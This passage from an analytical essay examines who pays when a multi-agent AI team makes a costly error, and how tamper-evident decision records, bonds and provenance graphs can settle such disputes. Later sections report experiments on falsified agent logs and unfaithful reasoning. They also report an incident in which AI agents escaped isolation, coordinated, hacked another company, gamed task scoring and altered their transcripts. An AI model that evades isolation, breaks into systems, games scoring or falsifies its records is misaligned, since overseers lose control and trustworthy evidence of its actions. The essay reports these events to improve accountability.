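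Insolvency in the middle of the chain is worse. Suppose the hotel agent's company is insolvent and owes €180,000 in total, including €18,000 to the airline. Its only asset is a claim for €18,000 against the local agent's operator. That operator pays in full, but the money is split among all the creditors in proportion to their claims, so the airline gets €1,800. Accepting liability at a firebreak doesn't solve this, because an insolvent company can't pay what it owes. The contracts would have to require insurance or a deposit, or give the airline a direct claim against every subcontractor.

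Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how Harvard researchers have looked to medieval English animal law for ways to handle agents without a known operator. They compare AI systems that have clear owners to dogs, which may be harmless or dangerous but have someone to answer for them. Low-risk systems without an owner resemble foxes, which people tolerated, and high-risk ones resemble wolves, which people eliminated because they were dangerous and beyond human control. On this approach, the airline might let an anonymous agent suggest hotels but shouldn't let it take a payment.

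Payment companies are starting to build such rules into their systems. Mastercard introduced one in June 2026 that ties each agent to a verified principal and to spending limits, according to Forkast's *The 9th Circuit’s browser analogy leaves a liability vacuum*.

A more general objection is that some harm has no clear origin. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no single end. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of an agent that picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a shared platform, so nobody can trace its conduct to one human principal's choices. Liability by contract partly avoids this difficulty, because the airline only has to show that the hotel agent's company broke its contract, not find the original cause of the loss. But someone outside the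 chain, such as a passenger, has no contract with that company.

### Joint liability of all operators

Joint liability gives outsiders a stronger claim. The victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the operators, and the operators then divide it among themselves. A victim who can't see inside the team therefore doesn't have to work out which agent did what.

Suppose the 120 passengers each pay €150 for another room and claim €18,000 in total. A court finds the airline, the hotel agent's company and the bank equally at fault, so each should bear €6,000, but the hotel agent's company is insolvent. If each operator owes only its own share, the passengers lose €6,000. Under joint liability, they recover everything, and the airline and the bank pay €9,000 each. The same would happen if nobody could identify the hotel agent's operator.

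The drawback is that the richest company may pay for mistakes it could not have prevented. In the original case, the bank's agent made exactly the payment requested. A bank that risked €18,000 on every such transfer might refuse to work with agent teams, or charge a lot to do so. Business partners often accept joint liability for their firm's debts, but they share its profits and can usually inspect its accounts. The companies behind the hotel team don't share profits and can't inspect the inner workings of one another's agents.

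But a bank that faced this risk might insist on seeing the flight date before it paid, which would prevent the loss cheaply. A reasonable compromise would make operators jointly liable unless they can show their own agents did what they should have. Every operator would then have a reason to keep good records, and the bank could escape liability by producing its own.

### How present law fits

Existing law contains parts of these answers, but lawmakers wrote most of it with a single company or AI system in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether current liability rules can deal with harm when responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

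#### California's AB 316

Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. Medsker and Virmani (2026) explain in *The accountability vacuum* that calling any failure "autonomous" seems to account for it, but draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and put it to use.

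The law removes one defense but doesn't make anybody liable. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and present evidence that others were at fault, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. In the hotel case, the airline and the hotel agent's company could blame each other.

Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence when several companies' systems interact. The wording suggests that all of them do, but her broader point still holds because the law provides no way to divide liability among them. She offers legislators three options: joint liability, liability in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the lead agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

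#### European rules

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop or commission AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. The airline is a deployer of its lead agent. It is less clear whether the airline also deploys a hotel agent that the lead agent chose at run time. Srinivasan notes that a deployer may not know which other agents worked on its behalf. The Act consists mainly of duties that regulators enforce, so it doesn't determine who compensates the airline.

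The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but announced its withdrawal in February 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats software as a product and makes producers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. If a producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective. But the directive protects individuals, so the airline could not use it to recover a business loss.

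#### Vicarious liability and agency

Under vicarious liability, employers answer for wrongs that their employees commit at work. Software is not an employee, and the judges in the chatbot cases treated its output as the company's own statements. The hotel agent belongs to another business, so it is closer to an independent contractor, and clients usually don't answer for a contractor's mistakes. Srinivasan adds that vicarious liability requires a principal who authorized the agent's actions, and that authorization is hard to establish when one company's agent recruits another's on its own.

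Agency law, which governs people who act for others, also covers some actions that nobody authorized. FKKS's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that if a principal knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorized act, a court may treat the act as authorized. If the hotel agent had corrected the date without asking, and the airline, knowing this, had sent its passengers to the rooms, the airline would have difficulty refusing to pay for the rooms.

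The companies that supply AI may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplied AI screening tools to employers, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether Workday was liable.

#### Disputes and contracts in 2026

The most prominent disputes of 2026 concern agents that broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, in The Indian Express, reports that by early October a Californian nonprofit had sued OpenAI over the attack, and federal and state authorities were investigating. Legal experts told the newspaper that courts have largely yet to confront the problem. These disputes concern one company's agents, so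 even a clear judgment may not show how to divide a loss among several operators.

On 1 October, two US senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. If it passes, both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability for hacking by those agents. Contracts, by contrast, are shifting liability to customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that one major provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by its AI. If the airline accepted such terms, it might be unable to recover its loss from the provider, even if the model caused it. The terms should not limit the passengers' claims, because the passengers never agreed to them.

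### Why reputation has little hold on agents

The last answer is that the agents themselves should be responsible. The best argument for this is that the law already holds artificial bodies responsible. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites company law, which assigns liability to the firm as a single legal entity rather than to its employees, and suggests creating similar structures for groups of agents. The hotel team could then have its own bank account and debts.

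But creditors benefit from a company's legal personality only if the company has money. If the airline registered its team as a company with €100 in capital and closed it at 20:00, the company would protect the airline from claims and leave the victims with €100. A team with legal personality would therefore need enough capital to pay claims, and rules like Delaware's that keep it open to claims for some time after it dissolves.

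Punishing an agent cannot take the place of money, because the agent may be gone or its operator may start another. A bad reputation might still affect an agent's next job, but only if the agent keeps its name.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) used a mathematical model to study what happens when players can freely change their names. In each round, players meet a random partner and either cooperate or cheat. They each get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1.

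If names are permanent, the players can adopt a rule: cheat only against someone who broke the rule in the previous round. Cheating a cooperator then gains a player 1 extra point, but in the next round the cheater accepts the punishment and gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2 points. Cheating brings no net gain on average as long as the player has at least an even chance of still being in the game for that next round.

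If players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer and avoid punishment. The players could all stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that when mistakes sometimes happen, no stable set of strategies produces much more cooperation than distrusting every newcomer. Newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment until they have earned a good reputation, so honest newcomers suffer for other people's dishonesty.

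The hotel team's lead agent is harder to discipline than these players because it has no next round in which to lose points. Its operator does have later rounds, but giving an agent a new name can hide its link to the operator.

The airline could require new agents to prove themselves on small jobs first. Tomašev and colleagues suggest limiting the value of transactions for agents with a poor or short record and overseeing them more closely. A new hotel agent might start with refundable bookings of up to €500. Such a limit is of little use to an airline that needs 120 rooms tonight, and an operator could build a good record on easy tasks and then handle a large one carelessly.

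Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which makes it expensive to start again under a new name but also keeps out honest participants who expect to earn little. The other is to give each person a single pseudonym that can't be replaced and doesn't reveal who they are. For agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the operator, because one operator can create thousands of agents. Even then, the same owners might get a second pseudonym by founding another company.

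### Bonds and insurance

A bond gives an operator something to lose even if its agent disappears. Tomašev and colleagues propose a version in which the agent that accepts a task deposits money with a neutral party before it starts. The work counts as successful unless the agent that assigned it objects within a set period and deposits a matching sum. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the first agent gets its deposit back.

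Suppose the hotel agent's company can save €300 by skipping its checks, and the airline detects this a quarter of the time. If the company forfeits a bond of B euros whenever the airline catches it, carelessness costs it 0.25B on average. The bond removes the incentive to be careless if

0.25B ≥ 300,

so it must be at least €1,200. In general, the bond has to be at least the amount saved divided by the probability of detection.

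If the company was careless anyway and this led to an €18,000 booking for the wrong night, the €1,200 bond would leave the airline €16,800 short. The bond needed to deter carelessness depends on what the operator saves by being careless, so it can be much too small to compensate the victim.

A bond of €18,000 would achieve both, but it would tie up money. If the company could otherwise earn 8% a year and the airline has 90 days to object, the larger bond would cost about €355, more than the €300 the checks would have cost. The €1,200 bond would cost about €24.

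The required bond also depends heavily on the chance of detection. If the airline notices carelessness only when a booking fails, and one in 50 careless bookings fails, the bond must be €15,000, nearly as much as the loss itself. Each task also needs its own bond. If the company ran 50 tasks at once on a single €1,200 bond, it could save €15,000 by being careless on all of them and would risk only €1,200. If the neutral party returned the bond when the team dissolved at 20:00, nothing would be left to forfeit by the time the passengers reached the hotels.

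Insurance can cover losses that exceed a small bond. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends starting with liability for the people who create or run agents and gradually adding compulsory insurance and deposits. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at a panel in Washington in October 2026 discussed a proposal for catastrophic AI risks that is based on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on insurance for nuclear accidents.

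For the hotel booking, the hotel agent's company could post a €1,200 bond and insure the remaining €16,800. The company would lose the first €1,200 itself, as with the excess on a car insurance policy, so it would have more reason to be careful than if it were fully insured. An insurer will normally want to know whom it is insuring, so an anonymous operator may be able to offer only a bond. The airline should then limit that operator's agent to bookings no larger than the bond.

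## Keeping decision records after the team has dissolved

A contract, bond or insurance policy helps the airline only if the airline can show what each agent did. That evidence has to exist by 20:00, three hours before anyone knows there is a dispute. Agent software usually writes some kind of log as it runs, but whether the log can settle the dispute depends on what it contains and who wrote it.

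### What the record of the wrong booking should contain

An activity log lists what a program did and when. The airline's log might show that its lead agent sent a request to the hotel agent at 18:55 and that the payment agent transferred €18,000 at 19:41. A decision record adds what entitled the agent to act and what information it had. The table shows a decision record for the lead agent's request, assuming the airline cancelled the flight on 13 March.

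| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Request 120 rooms for the night of 14 March |
| Decider | Lead agent, run 0313-A |
| Mandate | Spend up to €20,000 on rooms for passengers of the cancelled flight, until 20:00 |
| Information seen | Flight record: no evening flight on 13 March, 120 passengers need rooms that night |
| Alternatives | No other night considered |
| Objections | None from the hotel agent or the checking agent |
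| Approval | None required |
| Time | 13 March, 18:55 |
| Model version and operator | The exact version of the model and its instructions; the airline |

The "information seen" entry reveals the error, because the flight record has 13 March and the decision has 14 March. The time of the request also hints at it, since stranded passengers usually need rooms the same night, but doesn't show what the agent knew. If the flight record had also contained 14 March, the mistake would have come from the airline's data. The software should save a copy of the data the agent read, because an agent that misread the date would probably repeat the mistake in its own summary.

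Leaving out one entry can make the rest of a log useless. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows an agent's call to a database but not the query or the results, so an auditor knows the call took place but can't reconstruct it. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on information that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log covers. The airline's rule was to book only the night of the cancellation, so a log that omits the night of the stay can't show whether the lead agent obeyed it.

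The entry "Objections: none" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the checking agent found nothing wrong, that it never looked at the date, or that the software failed to save its objection. Nian and colleagues treat this ambiguity as an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of the work. In the hotel case, the checking agent could also list what it compared, such as the price and the number of rooms. If the date were missing from that list, the airline would have reason to think the agent had not checked it.

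### Why four logs can miss the handoff

The hotel team leaves four logs, two at the airline and one each at the hotel agent's company and the bank. Suppose the lead agent's log shows only that it sent a request, while the hotel agent's log shows it received one for 14 March. The airline could claim that its agent wrote 13 March and that the other company's software changed the date. All four logs may be accurate, but none contains both what the lead agent sent and what the hotel agent received.

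An opinion article in Observer, an American business publication, describes the same gap in a chain of medical agents that ends with a patient receiving the wrong medication. Each company's log covers only its own system, so none records what the diagnostic agent passed to the prescribing agent. The article argues that companies are unlikely to close the gap on their own, because a record of the handoff would also show who is to blame, and that pressure will probably come from customers. In aviation, insurers and buyers forced companies to keep maintenance records.

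*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examined a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft requires an audit log to record the action an agent requested, but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the draft's minimum requirements by recording "book hotel rooms" without a date.

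One remedy is for the hotel agent to return a signed copy of the exact request before it starts work. Both companies then store the same message under the same reference number, and neither can later claim that the request gave a different date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping such records coherent across organisations to whoever operates the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates the agents. Here that would be the airline, which can require signed receipts as a condition of the booking but can't make the bank open its internal logs.

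### What identifies an agent that no longer exists

"Lead agent" is the name of a role, and the airline may start another lead agent the next evening. A record therefore needs an identifier for the instance, which is one particular run of the agent. If the lead agent crashes at 19:15 and the duty manager appoints a replacement, records that give only the role would make it look as if the replacement had made its predecessor's decisions.

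The airline can also keep a description of how the instance was set up. To check whether an agent was the one a company had documented, Zhao compares identifiers for the model, the descriptions of its tools, and controls such as the approval step with the versions in force at the time. The controls matter because a company can change what an agent is allowed to do without changing the model. The airline could later use this description to rerun the same version of the agent in tests.

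It is reasonable to treat a restored agent as the same agent if the software reloads its saved conversation, its mandate is still valid, and the record shows the interruption. A fresh copy with the same model and instructions but without the saved conversation lacks that continuity with the original agent.

Finally, the record has to connect the instance to an operator. Shared accounts can break this connection. In a teaching example by Zhao, a company's mail system shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account, and nobody can tell from the records which happened.

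An operator may fail to recognise its own agents' actions. On 17 July 2026, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether a breach there had affected OpenAI's data, not yet knowing that its own agents had broken in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an internal alert followed on 19 July and that OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement the next day, a week after the attack had peaked.

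### Tracing the date through a provenance graph

Identifiers allow decisions to be linked in a provenance graph, a diagram of where each piece of information came from. The World Wide Web Consortium published a common format for provenance, called PROV, in 2013. PROV describes entities, such as documents and data; activities, which use entities and produce new ones; and agents, the people, organisations or programs responsible for an activity. It can also show that one agent acted on behalf of another.

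For the hotel booking, the airline could build the graph as follows:

1. The flight record is an entity containing the date 13 March.
2. The activity "write request" used the flight record and produced the room request, which contains 14 March. The lead agent carried it out on behalf of the airline.
3. "Find rooms" used the request and produced the booking. The hotel agent carried it out on behalf of its company.
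4. "Check booking" used the booking and produced a note without objections.
5. "Pay" used the booking and the note and produced a receipt for €18,000.

An investigator starts at the receipt and follows the links back. The booking and the request both have the date 14 March, but the flight record has 13 March, so the date changed in step 2. The graph has no link between "check booking" and the flight record, which suggests that the checking agent never read the record and had nothing to compare the date with.

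Nian and colleagues point out that ordinary logs show what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer those dependencies. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a record that traces commands across several principals. It notes that an existing IETF draft for agents' audit records, designed with the EU's logging rules in mind, provides for only one writer and does not trace commands in this way.

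A graph is only as accurate and complete as the links the companies supply. If the hotel agent's company doesn't use the airline's reference number for the request, the graph splits into two unconnected parts at the handoff. If software adds a link to the flight record whenever the checking agent could have opened it, the graph will show a check even when none took place.

### What a hash chain proves

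The airline might be tempted to change the date in its log once it learns of the loss. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a program computes from data, and changing the data changes the code. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row of the log has a number, the hash of the row before it and its own hash. As a formula,

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, rᵢ),

where H is the hash function, i is the number of the row and rᵢ is its content. Suppose the hotel log has four rows, for the request, the booking, the check and the payment.

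1. The software hashes the first row together with a fixed starting value to get h₁.
2. It hashes the second row together with h₁ to get h₂, and continues until it has h₄.
3. At 20:00 the airline sends h₄ to an outsider.
4. Months later, an investigator recomputes the chain from the first row and compares the result with the outsider's copy.

If the airline later changes only the date in the first row, from 14 March to 13 March, the stored hashes no longer match. If it also recomputes all four hashes, the chain is consistent again but ends in a different h₄. Only a comparison with the outsider's copy reveals this, which is why *aiAuthZ* recommends storing the last hash somewhere the operator can't alter it. A change made before 20:00 would already be part of h₄, so the comparison would miss it. Sending the hash after every important decision leaves less time to change the record undetected.

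A valid chain doesn't show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a system of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, and Zhao proves that a log's own seals can't establish it. If the checking agent objects to the date and the airline's software leaves the objection out before computing the next hash, the airline's log is identical to the one it would have produced had the agent not objected. Nobody who reads only that log can tell whether the agent objected.

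A valid hash chain doesn't show that the log is true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to a harness, the program that runs an agent and writes its record. They then made the harness write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

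Records can also have gaps even when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used programming tool, rejects some of its model's replies, such as those with several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet the records looked complete.

#### A second writer

Careful readers often fail to detect false records. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked models and people to distinguish the altered records from untouched ones. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the untouched records. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 85%, but it also suspected 42% of the untouched records.

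A second record worked far better. Dai and colleagues placed a separate program between the harness and the outside world, where it logged every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They compared this record with the harness's own to find what the harness had left out or added. Under rules fixed beforehand, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The model's supplier also had its own copies of all 708 calls, which the operator can't edit, and these matched the second record exactly.

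The experiment covered single agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, all under one operator, so it doesn't show how well the method works across companies. The method also misses some information. For example, the second record contains only a success or failure code for the last program an agent runs, not that program's full output. But the principle still applies to the hotel case, where the airline's flight database could act as a second writer. Its access log would show whether the checking agent had opened the flight record, whatever that agent claimed.

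Such a log is better for refuting a claim than for supporting one. Suppose the airline tells its insurer that an agent compares the date with the flight record before every payment. By Zhao's reasoning, a single payment refutes this if the database log is complete and shows no access beforehand. To support the claim, the airline would need a full list of payments from the bank and evidence of a comparison for each. If the database log for that hour is missing, the verdict should be "undecidable", because the agent may have checked the flight record without any surviving record of the access.

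None of the 16 frameworks Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Delay is unlikely to be the reason, because checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in tests by Nian and colleagues.

### Whether an agent's stated reasons are its real reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the airline could save this text as the lead agent's reasons. The evidence is mixed on whether such text gives a model's actual reasons. In experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2025, models that used a hint to answer a question mentioned the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. In 2026, Young tested 12 openly available models and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites both results.

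Reasoning can mislead without containing an obvious falsehood. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that were told to stay faithful to a source text but sometimes departed from it. With one type of source, a Claude Sonnet model argued in 65.1% of its reasoning that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o, an older model, typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude's reasoning looks responsible to a reader who doesn't know it was told to follow the source, so a record of reasoning should always include the original instructions.

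Other experiments suggest that agents' written reasoning does influence what they do. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents move around simple grid worlds. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the reasoning from a different decision and forced an immediate choice, the agents' actions followed the inserted text. But changes in what the agents believed did not consistently explain changes in what they preferred to do.

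*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found the gap earlier, in agents that carried out their stated decisions but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. The measured mismatch between statement and action varied about tenfold depending on how the researchers extracted the decision from the text, so any single percentage should be treated with caution. If the lead agent made this kind of mistake, its reasoning might mention 13 March and still end with a request for 14 March. An investigator could see the contradiction without having to trust the agent's account.

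The airline should therefore save the reasoning but label it as the agent's own account, because readers tend to forget that it is. In a study by Dai and colleagues, models that examined records overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words.

### Who should keep the records

In the incident command system, supervisors keep activity logs during an emergency, and a documentation unit collects them in a central file. At demobilisation, when people and equipment are released, a standard checkout form lists the documentation unit among those that may need to sign off before a crew leaves. The airline could similarly require a team's records to be delivered before the team is dissolved. An agent would keep its permission to upload its log until the recipient confirmed receipt, even after its permission to spend had ended.

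The airline still needs to decide who the recipient is.

| Custodian | Access | Cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead agent's operator (the airline) | Complete for its own agents, limited for the others | Low, because it already runs the coordinating software | High, because its own agent may be at fault |
| Each operator for its own agent | Best for each agent, but split among companies | Low for each company, high for an investigator who has to combine the logs | High for each company, though the logs can contradict one another |
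| Independent archive | Only what the companies deposit | Highest, because someone has to pay for storage and security | Low, unless one company pays for the archive |

Keeping all the records at the airline is convenient but becomes a problem if the airline is a party to the dispute. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log in the operator's own systems may reveal tampering but still leaves outsiders dependent on the operator. If each company keeps its own records, part of the evidence may be lost when one of them becomes insolvent or loses its data. An archive with full copies from all three companies would avoid both problems, but the passenger data and business secrets in it would make it a target for thieves.

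A better arrangement is for each company to keep its own records and send an independent archive only the records' hashes and a signed receipt for each handoff. This reveals almost nothing about the booking to the archive. In a dispute, each company must produce records that match its hashes or explain why it can't. The companies should also agree in advance how long to keep the records and who may demand them, because by 23:00 they may have opposing interests.

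### How long to keep them

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and migration, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products. Hotel bookings are not among the listed uses, so the rules would probably not cover the airline's team even then. Zhao objects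 that Article 12 requires logs without specifying which records would settle a particular question or who should write them.

Six months may also be too short, since companies can often bring claims over a broken contract for several years. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary and gives people a right to have it erased in many situations. It makes exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, but these don't justify keeping everything. A log of the hotel booking might include the passengers' names, phone numbers and medical needs, but the airline could prove which night its agent requested without them.

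Deleting a row from a hash chain would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting sensitive contents and calculating each row's hash from a fingerprint of the contents, not from the encrypted copy. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted copy and leaves the fingerprint, so the chain can still be verified. The airline would have to keep the date of the stay outside the encrypted part, or it would erase its main evidence along with the phone numbers. Someone could also recover short data, such as a phone number, from its fingerprint by hashing every possible value and looking for a match. Adding a secret random value to the data before hashing, and erasing that value later, prevents this.

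### Learning from the record

A well-kept record doesn't by itself prevent the next wrong booking. Human projects often lose what they learned when their members move on. *Harvesting Project Knowledge* (Schindler and Eppler, 2003) links this "project amnesia" partly to the pressure at the end of a project, when new tasks are already waiting. The hotel team has a similar problem, because its members stop or go straight back to other work.

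Human teams counter this loss with debriefs, in which they discuss what happened and agree on what to change. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 participants. On average, debriefs improved performance by about 25% over a control condition (d = 0.67). The effect was similar for teams and individuals, and for simulated and real work.

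The individual results probably varied a lot. An evidence summary from the Australian Catholic University rates a meta-analysis of 31 studies, apparently the same one, as modest in quality because the studies varied in quality and in the size of their results. It also cites a second meta-analysis, of 61 studies, that supports the benefit.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli count a discussion as a debrief only if participants take an active part, they aim to improve and not to judge, they discuss specific events, and the information comes from more than one source. Keeping a diary doesn't qualify, so a decision record alone would not either. The aim of improving without judging conflicts with accountability, because a decision record exists partly so that someone can assign blame. People who expect punishment become defensive and share less, and AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from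 a US health agency, advises medical teams not to blame individuals.

A blame-free debrief may not make an agent more candid, because an agent has no career to protect. But its company may tell its staff to admit nothing for fear of losing the contract. The airline could hold two reviews, a technical one in which the companies agree not to use each other's statements as evidence, and a later one that decides who pays. Both would use the same original records, and only statements made in the technical review would be protected. The technical review should lead to a change in the system, such as copying the date directly from the flight record. The meta-analysis that found a 25% improvement studied people, who remember what they discussed, and there is no direct evidence that a debrief among agents would help nearly as much.

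### When agents form a team without permission

The preceding arrangements assume that somebody sets up the team and can specify what to record. The attack on Hugging Face shows how much harder record-keeping is when nobody does. OpenAI had meant its agents to work in isolation, but many of them found a way to communicate and organised themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed part of what happened. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total.

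The surviving records were unusually rich, including a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. From these, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also worked out the order of the main events, identified the models involved and found that some agents had directed the work of others. Because no mandate existed for any of this, the investigators could establish who gave instructions but could not trace those instructions to a grant of authority.

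To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked small parts, an unknown share ended early, and some agents had communicated elsewhere. METR never learned why so many agents stopped at about the same time on 12 July.

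METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. These cases were minor and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. It thought it unlikely that agents had changed the message board in any important way, but it could not be certain because they had gained control of some of OpenAI's systems before anyone made the copy. An outside party holding regular hashes of the board could have exposed later changes. A second recorder beyond the agents' reach could have helped expose false entries in the transcripts.

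METR also could not be certain of the agents' motives. It had their written reasoning, which is limited evidence, and concluded only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how software was scoring their task. There was too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR found no sign that the analysis agents had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed.

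OpenAI set the period under investigation, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It said the report explicitly noted any redaction important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that, while drafting the report, it considered whether harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own findings.

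All these agents ran on one company's systems, and that company cooperated. If the members of an unauthorized team belonged to several companies, no lead operator would have collected receipts, and no contract would give an investigator access to the other companies' logs. Such a team would leave records only if each operator logged all its agents by default, including those it expected to work alone.
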